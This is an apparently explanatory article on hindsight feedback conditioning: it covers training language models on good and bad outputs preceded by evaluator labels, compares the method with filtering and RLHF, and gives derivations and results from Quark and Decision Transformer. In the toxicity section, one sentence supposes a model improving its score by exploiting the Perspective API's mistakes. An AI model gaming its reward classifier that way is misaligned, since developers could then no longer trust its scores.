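# Hindsight feedback conditioning for language model training

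## What is hindsight feedback conditioning?

Hindsight feedback conditioning is a method of training a language model on both good and bad outputs, each preceded by a label that gives an evaluator's judgement of it. The evaluator can be a person, a classifier, a program that checks answers or another language model. The label can be a word such as "Good", a special token that stands for a range of scores, an instruction reworded to fit the output, or a written critique. The model learns to predict good outputs after favourable labels and bad outputs after unfavourable ones. A user who wants a good output then puts a favourable label in the prompt. The method is called "hindsight" because the evaluator judges each output after it is produced, even though the label comes before the output in the training text.

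Researchers published the main versions between 2022 and 2025, under names such as conditional training, Chain of Hindsight and feedback-conditional policy. The usual alternative is a simpler procedure that drops the bad outputs and trains on the good ones. Much of the debate is about whether keeping the bad outputs helps enough to justify the extra work.

### Next-token prediction and its loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It generates text by drawing a token from those probabilities, appending it and repeating the step. Training runs on text that already exists. At each position the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really does come next, and adjusts the model's parameters to raise it. The quantity that training reduces,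 the loss, is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. For a prompt x and an output of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, it is

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where p(y₂ | x, y₁) is the probability of the second output token given the prompt and the first output token. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6.

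Pretraining applies this loss to every token of a huge collection of text. The result is a model that continues text in the manner of its sources, poor ones included. Supervised fine-tuning carries the training on with a smaller set of prompts, each paired with an output worth imitating. Take a request to summarize a post from an advice forum, followed by a summary:

> Summarize: My landlord wants six weeks to return my deposit. The lease says two. Do I write a letter or sue? **A tenant asks how to deal with a landlord who is keeping a deposit longer than the lease allows.**

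Only the summary, in bold, counts towards the loss. The training program multiplies the loss terms for the prompt tokens by zero, which is called loss masking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons: the model is meant to write responses, and a loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. The model isn't trained to predict the masked tokens, but they stay in its input, so its prediction of the summary still depends on the landlord's six weeks. Most versions of feedback conditioning also mask the label, so the label affects the prediction of the output but the model isn't trained to write labels.

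Masking the whole prompt is conventional but may not be the best choice. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models with different weights on prompt and output tokens. The conventional weights, zero for prompt tokens and one for output tokens, never gave the best average score in any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. The best weights scored 6.55 percent higher on average, but this overstates their advantage because they were chosen from 35 settings for each pairing using the same benchmark scores.

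### What to do with a bad output

Suppose that the model wrote the summary above itself, before any fine-tuning, and that on another try it wrote this one:

> A tenant is upset because the landlord has raised the rent.

The post doesn't mention a rent increase, so an evaluator approves the summary about the deposit and rejects the one about the rent. Filtered training deletes the rejected summary and fine-tunes the model on the approved one, using exactly the training text already shown. In fine-tuning, this procedure is also called rejection sampling fine-tuning. It samples several outputs for each prompt, usually from the reference model (the model before this stage of training), keeps those that the evaluator approves, and trains on them with the ordinary loss. Filtering also works on pretraining text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues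 (2023) scored every document and discarded those whose average score fell below a threshold.

The waste can be large, especially on hard problems. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, sampled 192 answers to each of 100 counting problems of mixed difficulty, 19,200 in all. After a program removed wrong and duplicate answers, 7,961 remained. Only 595 of these were for the 34 hardest problems, and the model learned nothing from five problems because they had no correct answers. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, also object that a model trained only on approved outputs may not learn to recognise and correct errors.

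Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the rejected summary. In the standard method, people compare outputs, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an output. The language model then writes new outputs and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) raises the probability of outputs that score better than expected and lowers the probability of those that score worse. Another network, the value network, estimates the expected score. Because the reward model is imperfect, developers also keep the language model close to the reference model by subtracting a penalty, β log(p/p₀), from each reward. Here p and p₀ are the probabilities that the current model and the reference model give to the output, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the current model's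 outputs, log(p/p₀) is the KL divergence between the two models, a measure of how much their probability distributions differ.

The people who developed feedback conditioning objected mainly to this machinery. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) noted in *Quark* that the additional models often double the number of parameters to train. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* that PPO is complex and sensitive to its settings, and that filtering wastes data. They looked for a method without these faults.

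The complaint has since lost some of its force. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), now a common choice for training models to reason, needs no value network because it compares each output with the average of a group of outputs to the same prompt. Chaudhry's experiments also replaced the reward model with a checking program and set the KL penalty to zero, but they still had to sample new outputs from the current model at each of 300 steps. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that filtered training matched or outperformed PPO, although GRPO led filtered training by 8 to 11 percentage points on Chaudhry's task.

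Feedback conditioning keeps the next-token loss and puts the judgement in the input as a label c. Every term p(yₜ | x, …) in the loss becomes p(yₜ | c, x, …), and nothing else has to change. The model is then trained to predict both summaries. Training raises the probability of the sentence about the rent, but it does so when the input contains an unfavourable label, which no user will put in a prompt.

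### From control codes to labels for quality

Training a model on text preceded by a description is an older idea than judging the model's outputs. In *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, Ficler and Goldberg (2017) trained a small network on about 2.8 million sentences from film reviews. The network received six properties with each sentence: its length, its theme, the reviewer's rating of the film, and three separate labels for whether it was professional, personal or descriptive in style. Some values came from the website's records and others from rough rules, such as counting a sentence with "I" or "my" as personal. A user could then set the six values to ask for a short, positive, colloquial sentence about the acting.

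Ficler and Goldberg also made an early comparison of labelling and filtering. They compared their network, which was trained on all the labelled sentences, with networks trained only on sentences that had the wanted properties. The networks trained on filtered data sometimes predicted new text better when the request named one or two properties and many sentences matched. As requests grew more specific, fewer sentences matched, and the network trained on all the sentences predicted better.

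In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a language model with 1.63 billion parameters, trained on 140 gigabytes of text. They placed a control code, a token that names the source or kind of text, at the start of each training sequence and trained the model with the usual loss. The code then steered generation. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote about a knife handle pulled through a hole when using the horror code, and continued with "is a tool and this one does the job well" when using the reviews code. Users could also add a star rating to the reviews code.

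A star rating in CTRL describes a reviewer's opinion of a product, and the sentiment value in Ficler and Goldberg's data describes an opinion of a film. Neither grades the writing, so a one-star review can be excellently written. Researchers moved to feedback conditioning when they used the code to grade the text itself. Lu and colleagues did this in 2022 with tokens for levels of reward. They drew on control codes and on return-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which a model predicts actions from a target score. Korbak and colleagues marked each sentence or line of pretraining text as good or bad.

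CTRL's codes label kinds of text, and somebody may want any of those kinds, including horror and legal advice. When labels mark quality instead, hardly anybody wants text under "bad", so examples with an unfavourable label are worth including only if they improve what the model writes under the favourable one.

### One example in five formats

Each method turns the two summaries of the landlord post into different training texts. Below, bold marks the tokens that count towards the loss, and an ellipsis stands for the rest of the post.

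Filtered training produces one text, with no label:

> Summarize: My landlord wants six weeks … **A tenant asks how to deal with a landlord who is keeping a deposit longer than the lease allows.**

With reward tokens, the evaluator gives every output in a large pool a numerical score, and the training program sorts the pool into equal groups. Lu and colleagues used five groups in their experiments on toxic language and on sentiment, and put each group's token before the prompt. If the two summaries fall into the highest and the lowest group, the texts are:

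> *(token for the top fifth)* Summarize: My landlord wants six weeks … **A tenant asks how to deal with a landlord who is keeping a deposit longer than the lease allows.**
>
> *(token for the bottom fifth)* Summarize: My landlord wants six weeks … **A tenant is upset because the landlord has raised the rent.**

The loss in *Quark* is not quite the plain one, since it includes a KL penalty that holds the model near the reference model.

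Chain of Hindsight joins both summaries in a single text, so that the model reads the bad one before it predicts the good one:

> Summarize: My landlord wants six weeks … Bad: **A tenant is upset because the landlord has raised the rent.** Good: **A tenant asks how to deal with a landlord who is keeping a deposit longer than the lease allows.**

Liu and colleagues varied the wording of the labels, using forms such as "a bad summary is" and "a better summary is". They masked the labels in the loss because training the model to predict them hindered generation. By contrast, the objective that Korbak and colleagues give for labelled pretraining text includes the labels among the tokens to predict. The bold type follows Liu and colleagues' formula, which includes the tokens of every output in the loss, though elsewhere in the paper they describe averaging the loss over the last output only.

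Hindsight instruction relabeling has no separate label. It changes the instruction until the output fulfils it, an idea that comes from hindsight experience replay, a technique for training agents to reach goals. Zhang and colleagues worked with reasoning problems and used two instructions, "Generate a correct answer to this problem" and "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". Carried over to summaries, the texts become:

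> Write a correct summary of this post: My landlord wants six weeks … **A tenant asks how to deal with a landlord who is keeping a deposit longer than the lease allows.**
>
> Write a wrong summary of this post: My landlord wants six weeks … **A tenant is upset because the landlord has raised the rent.**

The text about the rent now does what the instruction asks. Zhang and colleagues add two terms to the ordinary loss. One makes each output less likely under the instructions of other examples, and the other keeps the model's outputs varied.

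A written critique can hold more than a grade. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, point out that "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might both shrink to a score of 0.8. They enclose the critique between two special tokens and place it before the prompt:

> *(critique begins)* The summary is accurate and covers the point of dispute. *(critique ends)* Summarize: My landlord wants six weeks … **A tenant asks how to deal with a landlord who is keeping a deposit longer than the lease allows.**
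>
> *(critique begins)* The summary is clear and brief, but the post mentions no rent increase. *(critique ends)* Summarize: My landlord wants six weeks … **A tenant is upset because the landlord has raised the rent.**

The critique of the rejected summary contains praise and blame, and the model can learn from both. In this format, the critique describes the output that follows it. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar name, "feedback-conditioned modeling", for a different setup, in which the critique is about a first attempt and the model learns to write the revision.

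After training, a user with a new post to summarize supplies the favourable label and leaves the output to the model:

| Training method | Prompt after training |
|---|---|
| Filtered training | Summarize: *(new post)* |
| Reward tokens | *(token for the top fifth)* Summarize: *(new post)* |
| Chain of Hindsight | Summarize: *(new post)* Good: |
| Hindsight instruction relabeling | Write a correct summary of this post: *(new post)* |
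| Written critique | *(critique begins)* The summary is accurate and covers the main point. *(critique ends)* Summarize: *(new post)* |

No evaluator takes part at this stage. During training the label recorded a judgement of an existing summary, but in the prompt it describes a summary the model has not yet written, which may or may not match the label.

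## What does a model learn when the evaluation comes before the output?

When given the label "Good", a model that fits its training data perfectly writes each output as often as it appeared among the good examples. Bayes' rule turns this into a formula that shows how far one round of training can improve a model, and why filtered training has the same target.

### Three summaries and one label

Suppose the reference model always writes one of three summaries of the landlord post. Half the time it writes that the landlord has raised the rent, which is wrong. Another 30 percent of the time it writes "A tenant has a problem with a landlord", which is true but vague. The other 20 percent of the time it writes the accurate summary about the deposit. The evaluator is a panel of people with different standards, and one of them judges each sample. They approve the rent summary 10 percent of the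 time, the vague summary 50 percent and the deposit summary 90 percent.

In 1,000 samples, the panel approves 50 of the 500 rent summaries, 150 of the 300 vague ones and 180 of the 200 deposit ones, 380 in total. After the label "Good", a perfectly trained model therefore writes the deposit summary with probability 180/380, or 47 percent, up from 20 percent. After "Bad", it writes the rent summary with probability 450/620, or 73 percent.

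In general, let p₀(y | x) be the probability that the reference model writes output y for prompt x, and let q(c | x, y) be the chance that the evaluator gives this output the label c. By Bayes' rule, the probability of y given the prompt and the label is

p\*(y | x, c) = p₀(y | x) · q(c | x, y) / q(c | x)

where q(c | x) is the share of all outputs to the prompt that receive the label, 0.38 for "Good" in the example. The model keeps its old preferences but multiplies each by the chance that the output earns the label.

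A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to apply this formula in steps. It multiplies the old probability of each possible next token by a ratio: the chance that the output will earn the label if it continues with that token, divided by the chance before the token was chosen. Suppose the model has written "A tenant is upset because the landlord has", and outputs with this opening earn the label "Good" 40 percent of the time. If adding "raised" lowers that chance to 4 percent, then "raised" is a tenth as likely when the model is conditioned on "Good" as it was before. The model has to learn these chances from the examples, since the evaluator judges only finished outputs.

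Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a developer can also sample from p\* without training, by discarding unacceptable samples and generating again. In the example, this takes an average of 1/0.38, or about 2.6, samples per acceptable output, and an evaluator has to judge every one. With training, the extra generation and evaluation happen before the model is used.

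### Why the ordinary loss leads to this distribution

Luo and colleagues derived the result for written critiques, but it holds for any label. The training program samples outputs from the reference model, collects a label for each and minimises −log p(y | x, c), where p is the model in training. Averaged over endless samples for one prompt, this loss equals

Σ q(c | x) · [H(c) + KL(p\*(· | x, c) ‖ p(· | x, c))]

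with the sum running over all labels. H(c) is the entropy of the target distribution for label c, a measure of its spread, which training can't change. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The loss is therefore lowest when the model matches p\* for every label that occurs. If a label never occurs with a prompt, its weight q(c | x) is zero, so the data for that prompt put no constraint on what the model writes after it.

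The same distribution also solves a reinforcement learning problem. Take log q(c | x, y), the logarithm of the chance that the output earns the label, as the reward, and subtract the usual KL penalty with β set to 1. The quantity to maximise is the average over the model's outputs of

log q(c | x, y) − log [p(y | x, c) / p₀(y | x)]

Bayes' rule allows p₀ · q(c | x, y) to be replaced by q(c | x) · p\*, and the average becomes

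log q(c | x) − KL(p ‖ p\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the model, so the maximum is again at p = p\*. In the example, the untrained reference model scores −1.38 on this objective and p\* scores −0.97, the logarithm of 0.38. A model that always writes the deposit summary scores only −1.71. It gets more reward, but the objective penalizes it heavily for moving so far from the reference model, which wrote this summary one time in five.

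Reinforcement learning and likelihood training minimise the KL divergence in opposite directions. Reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence, KL(p ‖ p\*), which requires a numerical value for log q(c | x, y). Nobody can compute that value when the evaluator is a person writing comments. Likelihood training minimises the forward divergence, KL(p\* ‖ p), which requires only samples of outputs and their labels. If the model can match p\* exactly, the direction makes no difference. Otherwise, the forward divergence mainly penalises the model for missing outputs that are likely under p\*, while the reverse divergence mainly penalises it for producing outputs that are very unlikely under p\*. Likelihood training therefore tends to produce more varied outputs, but also more bad ones.

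### What further rounds add

After one ideal round, the panel approves 64 percent of the model's summaries. The best possible figure is 90 percent, which the model would reach by always writing about the deposit. The model falls short because some panel members approve the rent summary, so that summary appears among the good examples and keeps 13 percent of the probability.

With a consistent evaluator, one ideal round would be enough. Luo and colleagues consider a checker that always accepts correct answers and always rejects wrong ones. The target then gives no probability to wrong answers, so the model is right every time. It produces correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model, so the ratio of clumsy correct proofs to elegant ones doesn't change.

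The gain from a round depends on how much the outputs' chances of approval vary. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that the relative gain from one exact round on a one-step problem equals the variance of these chances divided by the square of their mean. Here that is 0.0976/0.1444, or 0.68, which is the rise from 38 to 64 percent. An exact round therefore can't lower the approval rate, but it may barely raise it. In Russo's example, two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and the starting policy picks each half the time. One round raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1 percent of the possible improvement. A language model would likewise gain little from an evaluator whose verdicts barely depend on the output.

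The remedy is to repeat the procedure: sample new outputs under "Good", have the evaluator judge them afresh, and train again. Lu and colleagues built this into their method with reward tokens, adding new samples to a growing pool of old ones, and Luo and colleagues do it with critiques. If each round uses only new samples and the fit is perfect, the example develops as follows:

| Summary | Chance of approval | Reference model | After one round | After two rounds |
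|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent (wrong) | 10% | 50% | 13% | 2% |
| Vague | 50% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Deposit (accurate) | 90% | 20% | 47% | 67% |
| *Share approved* | | *38%* | *64%* | *76%* |

The model produces the vague summary more often after the first round and less often after that, because the summary's 50 percent chance of approval is above the average at the start but below it after one round. The share of summaries approved reaches 82 percent after the third round and passes 89 percent after the seventh.

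Brun and Sun (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that exact rounds always converge on the best result achievable with actions the starting policy sometimes takes. In one-step problems, k rounds multiply each output's reference probability by its chance of approval raised to the power k. The number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best approval rate grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. For the three summaries, their formula guarantees a result within one percentage point of the best approval rate after 11 rounds, though seven are enough.

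The proof assumes unlimited samples, and an output that starts at zero probability stays there. Neural language models rarely assign an output a probability of exactly zero, but very low probabilities have a similar effect in practice. If the model writes a certain output once in a million attempts and training draws a few thousand samples, they will almost certainly not include it.

Lowering β also raises the power, as extra rounds do. Korbak, Perez and Buckley give the solution of the KL-penalised problem for any β as p₀ · exp(r/β), rescaled to sum to one, where r is the reward. With log q(c | x, y) as the reward, this is p₀ · q^(1/β), so halving β from 1 to 0.5 has the same ideal result as a second round.

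In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) raise the power when the model is used instead. They trained robot-control models to predict actions after a label for better or worse than average, and removed the label from a tenth of the examples so that the same network also learned to predict without one. When using the model, they multiply the difference the label makes to the prediction by a weight w. In theory, this raises the label's influence to the power w without new samples or retraining. Performance rose with w up to a point and then broke down. A language model could combine its predictions with and without the label in the same way, but doing so one token at a time only approximates the power for whole outputs.

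### The same target as filtered training

Filtered training discards the 620 rejected summaries and trains on the 380 approved ones without a label. The best prediction for those 380 gives the deposit summary a probability of 180/380, the vague one 150/380 and the rent one 50/380, the same probabilities that the labelled model gives after "Good". The rejected summaries affect only what the labelled model writes after "Bad". Russo accordingly treats fine-tuning on selected outputs and conditioning on a high return as one method, "success conditioning", with a single target.

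Feedback conditioning also matches filtered training when the labels are finer, since asking for the top fifth of scores has the same target as discarding the other four fifths. The two also match over repeated rounds, as filtered training can also go from 38 to 64 to 76 percent. So with unlimited data and a perfect fit, keeping the bad outputs gains nothing. If feedback conditioning does better in practice, the reason must be limited data, the parameters that the two labels share, or how the model generalises to labels it has rarely or never seen with a prompt.

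The most obvious potential advantage of conditioning over filtering is that it makes better use of limited data. A rejected summary is still grammatical English about a tenant and a landlord, and a wrong solution to an equation can contain nine correct steps out of ten. The same network predicts outputs after both labels, so what it learns from a rejected output can improve its predictions after "Good". Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, made this argument formally for agents that learn from recorded behaviour. Their error bound for conditioning depends on all N recordings, while their bound for training on a filtered fraction ρ depends on only ρN, and ρ has to be tiny when good recordings are rare.

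But a model that has to write well after one label and badly after another has a harder task than a model that only has to write well. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that it may need more capacity, which uses up some of the benefit. It can also fail to learn to use the label, a problem that filtered training can't have. It then writes the same mixture as the reference model after both "Good" and "Bad", and 38 percent of its outputs are approved. If it uses the label weakly, the approval rate is between 38 and 64 percent.

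With filtered training, a model learns nothing from prompts that have no approved output, such as five of the problems in Chaudhry's experiment. With feedback conditioning, it learns what wrong answers to these prompts look like, and it may have learned from other prompts how answers after "Good" differ from answers after "Bad". If it applies that difference here, it can produce a better answer than any of its samples. Luo and colleagues compare this with image generators, which can draw a banana surfing after training on captions about bananas and captions about surfers. A model trained on "correct but wordy" and "brief but wrong" might likewise respond to "correct and brief". This may be the best reason to expect labels to provide something that filtering can't, but none of the proofs above supports it. They determine the model's behaviour only for labels that occur with the prompt, and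 its behaviour for other labels depends on how the particular network generalises.

### Return-conditioned reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers had faced the same questions a few years earlier. In their setting, an agent observes a state, such as the screen of a video game, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The sum of the rewards is the return. Standard methods learn to predict the return of each action and choose actions with a high predicted return. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed making the reward an input instead. The agent learns from its past which action went with which return, and then receives a command such as "get lots of reward within at most so much time".

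*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned the proposal into a working algorithm. In a very small environment, the agent could take all recorded stretches that began in a given state, lasted a given time and earned a given return, and calculate by counting what share began with each action. A neural network replaces the table of counts so that the agent can respond to commands that don't exactly match any recorded stretch. The algorithm alternates between training on stored episodes and acting on new commands, which set a target return somewhat above the average of the best episodes so far.

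The algorithm also stores only the episodes with the highest returns, so the trained agent may not reliably follow commands for low returns. This matters little when the aim is a high score.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen et al., 2021) applied the idea to fixed recordings, using the kind of network used for language models. The return still to come is placed before each state and action in a recording, and the network learns to predict the actions. A user sets a target return at the start, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the agent earns it. When Lu and colleagues adapted the method to language models, they treated the whole output as one action with one reward.

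Chen and colleagues also compared Decision Transformer with filtering. They trained the same kind of model, without returns, on the top 10, 25, 40 or 100 percent of the data, ranked by return. On eight robot-control datasets with plenty of data, Decision Transformer averaged 56.1 and the model trained on the top 10 percent averaged 56.7. In a second test, a grid puzzle, an agent must pick up a key to open a door much later. The training data were random walks, and random play solves the puzzle only 3.1 percent of the time. With 1,000 walks, Decision Transformer solved it 71.8 percent of the time, compared with 69.9 percent for a model trained only on successful walks. With 10,000 walks, the rates were 94.6 and 95.1 percent.

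The results were different for four Atari games, where the data were 1 percent of another agent's recorded play. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, the results were:

| Game | Decision Transformer | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All data, no returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
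| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

In every game, training on all the data without any labels beat every filter, so losing the discarded play hurt more than selecting the better play helped. Adding the returns helped further in three of the four games. Each figure comes from only three training runs, and the results vary widely, by about 98 points for Decision Transformer on Breakout. Still, the pattern matches the theory, which predicts that conditioning and filtering perform equally well when data are plentiful, and that conditioning can win when filtering leaves too little to learn from. The grid puzzle is a partial exception, since about 30 successful walks in a thousand were enough for filtering to keep up with conditioning.

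Chen and colleagues also asked the model for higher returns than any in the recordings. On some games, including Seaquest, the model then achieved a return above the best recorded one. This shows that a conditioned model can sometimes generalise beyond its best training example, though this isn't guaranteed.

### Luck and coverage

The early results came mostly from environments with little or no randomness. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed how the method can fail in random ones. In their gambling example, one action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. If an agent takes the two equally often and learns from the results in hindsight, a third of the cases where it earned 1 come from the gamble. Asked for a return of 1, it therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data doesn't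 help, because the agent has learned the frequencies correctly but treats lucky wins from the gamble as evidence that gambling is a good way to earn 1.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed that, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average return falls short of the requested return by at most ε(1/α + 2)H². Here H is the number of steps in an episode, ε is an upper bound on the probability that each step departs from a fixed rule, and α is a lower bound on the probability that the requested return occurs in the data. With no randomness the shortfall is zero, so asking for the best possible return produces the best possible behaviour, provided that the data contain that return. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to repeated rounds. It proves convergence to optimal behaviour in deterministic environments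 and, under certain conditions, near-optimal behaviour in environments close to deterministic. Outside these cases, a tiny change in the environment can cause a jump in performance.

Writing a single response involves no luck of this kind because, as Russo notes, choosing a token only appends it to the text. Conversations do involve luck, because the model doesn't control the user's next message, and Paster and colleagues list conversations among the tasks where conditioning on returns can mislead. Agents conditioned on returns also generally can't join the good first half of one recording to the good second half of another, even when both pass through the same state. This weakness hardly arises in text, because the state is everything written so far, so two outputs that have diverged never reach the same state again.

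For a single response, the remaining source of luck is error by the evaluator. Suppose that 5 percent of a model's answers to a hard question are correct, and that the evaluator gives the wrong verdict 5 percent of the time. It correctly approves 4.75 percent of all answers and mistakenly approves another 4.75 percent, so half the examples labelled "Good" are wrong. A model trained perfectly on these examples is right half the time after "Good", which is ten times its original rate but far below the evaluator's 95 percent accuracy. The bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues depends on rarity in the same way, because a given amount of randomness can reduce performance more when α is smaller.

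Whether another round helps depends on the kind of mistakes the evaluator makes. If they are random, a wrong answer that passed once will probably fail next time, and a second ideal round brings the model to 95 percent correct. If the evaluator always makes the same mistakes, for instance because it accepts a certain fallacy, the wrong answers that passed will pass again. The model then stays at 50 percent correct after the second round, while the evaluator approves everything the model writes. Filtered training has the same target and gives the same result as feedback conditioning in each case.

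Labels for exact scores also risk lowering a model's average score. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, showed that existing methods of imitating past behaviour according to its outcome don't always improve an agent. This doesn't contradict Russo's proof that an exact round never hurts, because that proof concerns a yes-or-no success that is itself the goal. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues that uses a score instead, one action always earns 0.9, and another earns 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. An agent that takes each action half the time averages 0.5. When asked for a return of 1, it always takes the second action, and its average falls to 0.1. Reward tokens could have the same effect if they favour an output that occasionally gets a perfect score over one that is reliably good.

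Paster and colleagues proposed replacing the return in the label with the average return of similar recordings, grouped in a way that luck doesn't affect. This raised the best score from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling example, from 0.8 to 0.99 in Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the number puzzle 2048. The maximum score in each is 1.0. The counterpart for language models would be to judge each output several times and put the average in the label. If the panel did this for the three summaries, a request for a 90 percent approval rate would produce the deposit summary every time, after a single round. However, averaging requires several times as many judgments and doesn't correct mistakes that every judge makes.

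Coverage is the limit that carries over most directly, because a label has to occur often enough for the model to learn which outputs go with it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed an environment with no randomness in which the number of recordings needed grows as 10^(H/2), where H is the number of steps, so ten steps need 100,000 recordings. Long answers can have the same problem. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each right 80 percent of the time, only about one solution in 87 is entirely correct. A filter would discard the other 86, even though most of their steps are correct. Feedback conditioning keeps them but labels them "Bad" without marking where each one went wrong.

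## How do reward tokens and attribute scores work in fine-tuning?

A score is the simplest kind of label. Quark turns each score into one of a few reward tokens and trains the model on its own outputs over many rounds. SteerLM, a method from NVIDIA researchers, puts scores for several qualities, such as helpfulness and humor, in the prompt and trains mostly on existing responses. OpenChat has no scores for individual responses and labels each one by its source.

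### Quark's training loop

Quark needs a reference model, a set of prompts and a program that scores outputs. Lu and colleagues add K new tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for each level of reward. Training then runs in a loop:

1. The reference model writes an output for every prompt. The scoring program scores the outputs, which form a pool.
2. The training program sorts the pool by score and divides it into K groups of equal size, each with its own reward token.
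3. The model trains on outputs from all K groups, with the group's token in front of each prompt.
4. The model writes new outputs with the top token in front of each prompt. These get scores and join the pool, and the loop returns to step 2.

Old outputs stay in the pool, but as better ones arrive, an output that used to be in the top fifth may fall into a lower group. The top token therefore represents a higher standard as training goes on.

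For an output y with reward token rₖ, the loss is

L = −log p(y | x, rₖ) + β Σₜ KL( p₀(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁, rₖ) )

and the training program draws equally often from each group. The first term is the ordinary next-token loss. The second compares the trained model with the reference model at every position in the output, using the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary: Σ p₀(v) log [p₀(v)/p(v)], summed over every token v. The usual penalty in PPO is cruder, since it looks only at the tokens the model happened to write. It also measures the divergence in the opposite direction.

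The effect of Quark's penalty is easy to calculate. Let d(v) be the share of a group's texts that continue with token v at some point. The loss is lowest when

p(v) = [d(v) + β p₀(v)] / (1 + β)

For toxicity, Lu and colleagues set β to 0.05, so the ideal prediction is a mix of about 95 percent the group's distribution and 5 percent the reference model's. Suppose the reference model continues "A tenant is upset because the landlord has" with "raised" 60 percent of the time, and no text in the top group does. With the top token, the ideal model still writes "raised" 2.9 percent of the time. The penalty helps keep the writing natural, but it also stops the model from dropping an unwanted continuation entirely.

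### Toxicity, sentiment and repetition

In their main experiment, Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, a 2019 OpenAI model, to be less toxic, using 85,000 sentence openings from a collection designed to draw out toxic text. The scores came from Google's Perspective API, which rates how rude or disrespectful a comment is, and K was 5. Training ran for 8,000 steps with 16 rounds of sampling and used about 100 hours of GPU time.

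For the test, each model generated 25 continuations of each of 10,000 harmless openings. Lu and colleagues also tried short-story prompts, which were not in the training data. They estimated fluency by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text was to a larger GPT-2 model. Lower perplexity suggests more fluent writing. The comparison included PPO and DExperts, an earlier method that steers GPT-2 with two helper models.

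| Model | Chance of a toxic text in 25 | Perplexity | Chance on story prompts | Perplexity on story prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.610 | 12.99 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.156 | 42.53 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.048 | 15.49 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.018 | 14.49 |

Quark's improvement over GPT-2 is far too large to be chance, but its lead over PPO is less certain. The Perspective API supplied both the training rewards and the test results, so a model could improve its score by exploiting the API's mistakes. Lu and colleagues also didn't repeat the training with enough random seeds to show how much the results vary. When people compared pairs of texts written from the first kind of prompt, they judged Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 12 percent of comparisons and more toxic in 12 percent. On story prompts, they judged Quark's text less toxic in 15 percent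 and more toxic in 8 percent. They also found Quark's text more fluent on both kinds of prompt.

The same settings worked for sentiment. Given openings that GPT-2 always continued negatively, Quark produced a positive continuation 46.6 percent of the time and PPO 43.1 percent. CTRL, which uses fixed control codes, did so 18.9 percent of the time.

Repetition was a harder test for Quark because a strong specialised method already existed. A small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia tends to repeat itself if it always picks the most probable token. In one sample, an officer is promoted to lieutenant colonel every year from 1951 to 1963. Lu and colleagues rewarded outputs with few repeated sequences of two, three or four tokens, and used eight reward levels. They compared Quark with unlikelihood training, which adds a term to the loss that directly lowers the probability of unwanted tokens.

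| Training | Repeated two-token sequences | Human rating for coherence | Human rating overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.2% | 2.55 | 1.96 |
| Quark | 39.9% | 3.20 | 2.77 |
| Unlikelihood training | 24.1% | 3.19 | 3.00 |
| Quark and unlikelihood training | 18.8% | 4.04 | 3.87 |

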